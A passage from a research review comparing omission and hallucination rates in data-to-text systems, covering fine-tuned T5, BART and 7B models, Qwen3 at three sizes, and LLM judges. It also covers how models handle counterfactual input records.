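| *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* | Three small models | 1.7B to 3.35B | Prompted | Czech and Slovak facts | Share of texts, by Kimi K3 | 7.1–9.7% | 3.6–12.8% |
| *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* | Two large models | 120B and 122B | Prompted | Czech and Slovak facts | Share of texts, by Kimi K3 | 0.3–0.5% | 0.6–0.7% |

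The QUINTD-1 figures in the last column also include misleading statements and stylistic errors, so they are somewhat higher than the hallucination rates alone.

No row gives counts of both omissions and hallucinations for a recent fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* is BART-base, which is small and several years old. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 but told their judge not to count omissions. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* reports separate counts for current models, but these were only prompted. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B from the Formula 1 benchmark comes closest, with separate figures for precision and coverage, but it had learned to reproduce fixed templates.

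### Fine-tuned T5 and BART

*UNIFIEDSKG* (2022) fine-tuned three sizes of T5 on 21 tasks that use structured data, including DART and ToTTo. Human annotators then judged 100 outputs per task and model:

| Model | Parameters | Correct on DART | Correct on ToTTo |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 220 million | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| T5-large | 770 million | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 87.7% | 81.3% |

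Size made little difference here, and no gap between neighbouring ranks was statistically significant. Across the generation tasks, omissions and contradictions were the common errors. Hallucination, in the narrow sense of content that cannot be verified from the input, was rare except on ToTTo, where the models tended to mention unhighlighted cells. Sundararajan and colleagues, however, found almost no unverifiable details in T5's ToTTo sentences about politics. The two studies may have given their models different amounts of the table, or classified such content differently.

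Where T5 improved with size, it was generally because it produced fewer contradictions. The largest model also paraphrased more freely, which can change the meaning. In one DART text it turned a rating of "5 out of 5" into "low". *UNIFIEDSKG* presents this as a use of domain knowledge, but a reader would take "low" to mean the opposite of what the record states.

Huidrom and colleagues compared fine-tuned systems with other kinds, using 30 WebNLG texts from each of 15 systems, 13 of them from a 2020 competition. The three rule-based systems had the lowest average rates, with 0.137 omissions and 0.182 additions per triple. The ten neural systems from the competition had higher rates on average, but much of the difference was due to two of them. The other eight averaged 0.179 omissions and 0.171 additions, close to the rule-based systems and below the two prompted models on both errors. The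 best of them, a T5 system, had 11 omissions and 8 additions in its 30 texts, while the weakest, a BART system, had 47 and 36.

So a system's quality mattered more than whether it was fine-tuned. The high addition rate of the prompted models is based on 60 texts from two models that are now old.

Unfamiliar data raised omissions more than additions. Across all 15 systems, the omission rate doubled from 0.144 to 0.301 when a record contained properties not in WebNLG's training data, while the addition rate rose only from 0.199 to 0.246. This fits the much higher omission rate that Faille and colleagues found when BART described unfamiliar records.

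Systems with more omissions also tended to have more additions, with a correlation of 0.72. Huidrom and colleagues suggest a common cause, and speculate that neural systems compensate for missing content by adding something else. A simpler explanation is that their annotation rules counted some errors twice. If a text shortened "AC Hotel Bella Sky Copenhagen" to "hotel bella sky copenhagen", annotators had to mark the full name as an omission and the short one as an addition. A system that altered many names would therefore have many omissions and additions even if it never dropped or invented a fact.

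### One BART model, two datasets

In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, six experts checked 100 WebNLG texts from each of three systems. They distinguished minor hallucinations, such as typos in names, from major ones, facts that the data do not support. Fine-tuned BART-base had major hallucinations in 40% of its texts and omissions in 25%. Prompted Llama 3.3 had far fewer of both, but it has about 500 times as many parameters and received explicit instructions, so the comparison does not show whether the difference comes from size or training method.

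The third system was a rule-based program that GPT-4.1 agents had written. The experts found omissions in 6% of its texts and no hallucinations. Because they checked only 100 texts, the true hallucination rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The study also had Llama 3.3 judge complete test sets:

| System | Omissions, WebNLG | Additions, WebNLG | Omissions, OpenDialKG | Additions, OpenDialKG |
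|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART-base | 52.6% | 51.0% | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 | 8.0% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Program by GPT-4.1 agents | 11.1% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 1.3% |

OpenDialKG pairs triples with utterances from dialogues. BART, fine-tuned separately on each dataset, made a tenth as many faulty additions on OpenDialKG as on WebNLG. It also reproduced the OpenDialKG reference texts almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 94, so the test utterances must have closely resembled those in training. So a small fine-tuned model can come close to a large prompted one on familiar material, at least in how rarely it makes faulty additions. A hallucination rate for BART-base therefore means little unless the dataset is also given.

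The judge is another source of error. It flagged omissions in about twice as many of BART's WebNLG texts as the experts did, a gap too large to be explained by chance in a sample of 100. For Llama 3.3, the two figures were close (8% and 6%). The judge was also marking texts from its own model, which makes its comparison of the two models doubtful.

### Fine-tuned 7B models in the GEM competition

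The GEM 2024 competition asked for descriptions of two to seven triples. Sedoc and colleagues had crowd workers rate 180 English texts from each system on each of six datasets. A higher rating means fewer errors:

| System | Components | No omissions | No additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules and Mixtral 8x7B with retrieval, not fine-tuned | 5.89 | 5.66 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and a second Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 5.60 |
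| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.57 | 5.24 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 5.43 | 5.31 |
| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 4.73 | 4.56 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules and fine-tuned T5 (0.2B) | 4.47 | 4.31 |

The two systems that consist of a single fine-tuned 7B model are 0.70 and 0.75 points apart, more than the distance from the better one to the top of the table. Since both models are the same size, size cannot explain the gap. Mistral is not always the better choice, because in Spanish Llama 2 scored about 0.2 points higher on omissions and tied with it on additions. For Spanish, the Llama 2 team trained a model directly on the language, while the Mistral team translated its English output.

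RDFpyrealb and DCU-NLG-Small both start from handwritten grammars, but DCU-NLG-Small then uses T5 to make the sentences more natural. Its texts were rated as more fluent, but about one point worse on both kinds of error. This suggests that a small fine-tuned model can make an accurate text less accurate, although the two grammars are different, so T5 may not be responsible for the whole loss.

These ratings are hard to convert into error rates. On the one dataset where the workers also rated WebNLG's human-written texts, those texts scored 5.14 for omissions and 5.05 for additions, well below RDFpyrealb's 5.74 and 5.41. Other crowd workers had already checked WebNLG's texts for these errors. Either that check missed many errors, or raters now compare everything with the smoother output of language models. A text that scores about 5 may therefore contain no errors.

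### Qwen3 at three sizes

Kasner and Dušek built QUINTD-1 from public data on weather, phones, ice hockey, health statistics and Wikidata entities, so that models could not have seen the test records in training. Human annotators marked at least one error in 76 to 86% of the texts from prompted 7B models, and GPT-4 marked at least one in 89 to 94%. For GPT-3.5, 60 to 75% of the texts had errors. The number and kind of errors depended on the data. Weather forecasts averaged more than eight errors each, while texts based on the short Wikidata records averaged 1.01 uncheckable claims and 0.11 incorrect ones.

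Song and colleagues returned to the same test records in 2026 with three sizes of Qwen3, each both prompted and fine-tuned on WebNLG. These are the average numbers of errors per text that GPT-5.1 marked, calculated from their results for each domain:

| Parameters | Prompted, all domains | Fine-tuned, all domains | Prompted, without weather | Fine-tuned, without weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.31 | 4.66 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
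| 8 billion | 1.32 | 1.53 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 32 billion | 1.02 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

From 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, errors fell by 87% in the fine-tuned models and by 56% in those that were only prompted. Fine-tuning made the smallest model worse and the largest one better. One plausible reason is that a large model can learn from WebNLG's short triples to stay faithful to the input data in general, while a small one learns the form of those texts and fails when the input looks different.

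The pattern has exceptions. Fine-tuning increased errors in phone descriptions at every model size, and the prompted 8B model did better than the prompted 32B model on two domains. All of these results are for domains outside the fine-tuning data, so they do not predict how Qwen3-1.7B would do on WebNLG.

Song and colleagues also tested 1.7B models distilled from a 32B model's descriptions of the target domains. The best model by their combined measure averaged 1.17 errors per text. Suitable training texts had nearly stopped it from inventing details, as it made 0.05 uncheckable claims per text, compared with 0.53 for the prompted model of the same size. It still got values wrong, with 1.13 incorrect claims per text.

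Three human annotators checked each system's output for 12 records per domain, using the best distilled model and the best 32B model for each domain. Across the five domains, they found an average of 2.56 errors per text for the fine-tuned 1.7B model, 1.98 for the prompted 1.7B model, 0.77 for the distilled models and 0.79 for the 32B models. Both language-model judges also rated the distilled models higher on coverage than the other two small models, so the distilled models' lower error counts did not come from covering less. However, these ratings do not count omissions, and the judges' prompt limited coverage to important content in four of the five domains.

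### Nine prompted models and two judges

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, from September 2026, gives the most detailed recent counts. The researchers turned questions and answers about local Czech and Slovak topics into 2,847 records of one to nine triples. Nine open-weight models described every record in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers. Two language models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, marked the errors in all 102,492 texts.

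Some records were factual. Others were counterfactual, with real entities in the wrong places, or fictional, with invented entities. Each model also had to guess which kind it was looking at, and the published error rates are ranges over these guesses. Weighting each rate by the number of records in its class gives one average per group:

| Models | Omissions, Kimi | Hallucinations, Kimi | Omissions, DeepSeek | Hallucinations, DeepSeek |
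|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (120B and 122B) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| Small (1.7B to 3.35B) | 8.7% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 14.1% |

The small models omitted information more than ten times as often as the large ones, by both judges' counts. They also hallucinated ten times as often by Kimi's count, but only twice as often by DeepSeek's. For the small models, Kimi counted slightly more omissions than hallucinations, while DeepSeek counted almost five times as many hallucinations as omissions.

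Kimi is the better judge of overall faithfulness. On 108 texts not used to write the judging prompt, its agreement with human scores was 0.71. DeepSeek's was 0.35, down from 0.56 on the texts used to tune the prompt. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.76 but was too expensive to run on the full set. These tests compared scores from 1 to 5, not the error labels, so nobody has confirmed Kimi's omission and hallucination rates. Kimi and DeepSeek also looked for all errors in a single pass, and this kind of check missed many omissions in the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues studied.

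Two features of the counting particularly affect the small models. The judges gave a text in the wrong language, or one that merely copied the triples, a single label for that fault and were told not to check for other errors. Between 21% and 35% of the small models' texts were labelled this way, mostly in Upper Sorbian, so these models' omission and hallucination rates would be higher if only usable texts were counted. The judges also had separate labels for wrong entities, wrong relations and reversed relations, so the two rates may leave out errors that the set definition would count as both omissions and hallucinations.

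The width of Kimi's range for small models, 3.6 to 12.8%, is also misleading. The paper reports that small and medium models hallucinated about twice as often on records they labelled fictional or counterfactual as on records they labelled factual. But one small model, Tiny Aya, labelled 78% of records fictional, while the other two rarely did. It therefore produced about four-fifths of the small models' texts in the "fictional" group and only 5% in the "factual" group. The difference in hallucination rates between the groups may mostly be a difference between Tiny Aya and the other two models.

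On Kimi's five-point faithfulness scale, Qwen3 1.7B scored 3.49, Gemma 4 E4B 4.46, Qwen3.5 9B 4.84, Gemma 4 31B 4.94 and gpt-oss-120b 4.96. Most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters, although scores this close to the maximum leave little room for larger models to score higher.

### Records that contradict what a model knows

A model that has learned that a battle took place in 1620 might not write 2013, even when the record gives that date. To test this, the researchers compared 912 factual records with their counterfactual and fictional versions. Kimi's scores averaged 4.49 for factual records, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. The penalty for contradicting known facts, which is the difference between the factual and counterfactual averages, was 0.049 points before rounding. With DeepSeek's scores for the same texts, it was 0.177 points, 3.6 times as much.

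Even the smaller figure for the penalty may result from bias in the judge, Kimi. On the 648 texts that people had also scored, Kimi scored more generously than people did, by 0.35 points for factual records but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This 0.19-point bias in favour of factual records is about four times the penalty. If the bias is similar in the full set, the true penalty could be zero, or counterfactual records could have come out slightly better.

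In some clear cases, Llama 4 Scout overrode the input data with its own knowledge. It replaced the date 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain with the historical one, 1620, and rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. Telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative changed the average score by only −0.012. Llama 4 Scout did worse by 0.19 points, while the small Gemma 4 E2B improved by 0.12.

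This is a weak test of conflict between the data and a model's prior knowledge, because the records contain local facts, such as those about a Slovak national park, that the model may never have learned. The small models classified 33 to 36% of the records correctly, when guessing would give 33%, and the best model reached 54%. The large models scored almost the same on records they labelled counterfactual (4.92) as on those they labelled factual (4.94). This suggests that labelling a record counterfactual does little by itself to lower the score, but many of those labels were wrong.

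The GEM competition used better-known facts from DBpedia and Wikidata, and there the effect looks larger. These are the human ratings for avoiding additions, from Sedoc and colleagues:

| System | Factual | Counterfactual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDFpyrealb (rules only) | 5.27 | 5.19 | −0.08 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.82 | 5.54 | −0.28 |
| OSU CompLing (fine-tuned Llama 2) | 4.91 | 4.49 | −0.42 |
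| DCU-NLG-PBN (fine-tuned Mistral) | 5.52 | 5.09 | −0.43 |
| SaarLST | 5.88 | 5.33 | −0.55 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.63 | 4.06 | −0.57 |

RDFpyrealb is a useful control because its rules contain no knowledge of the world. Its small drop indicates how much the raters disliked statements just for being false. The drop was at least three times as large for every system with a language model, including the two fine-tuned 7B models, so fine-tuning does not seem to remove the problem.

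Conflict with known facts may not be the only cause. The fine-tuned Llama 2 scored even lower on fictional records (4.28), which contradict no known facts, so unfamiliar combinations of names may be enough to cause errors. Its grammar rating also fell by 0.57 from factual to counterfactual records, so raters may have marked strange-sounding texts down on every question.

The results for prompted Llama 3.3 in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* fit the conflict explanation better. On GEM's records, the judge found additions in 2.7% of the model's factual texts, 1.8% of its fictional texts and 20.9% of its counterfactual texts. But the judge was also Llama 3.3, and could have marked a faithful sentence as wrong because it contradicted the same memorised fact. Results for the study's rule-based programs suggest some bias of this kind. These programs cannot correct a fact from memory,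 yet their rates of additions rose from 2.1–5.0% on factual records to 5.4–7.1% on counterfactual ones. That rise is much smaller than Llama 3.3's, so part of the model's increase is probably real. The size of that part is unknown because the experts checked only WebNLG texts.
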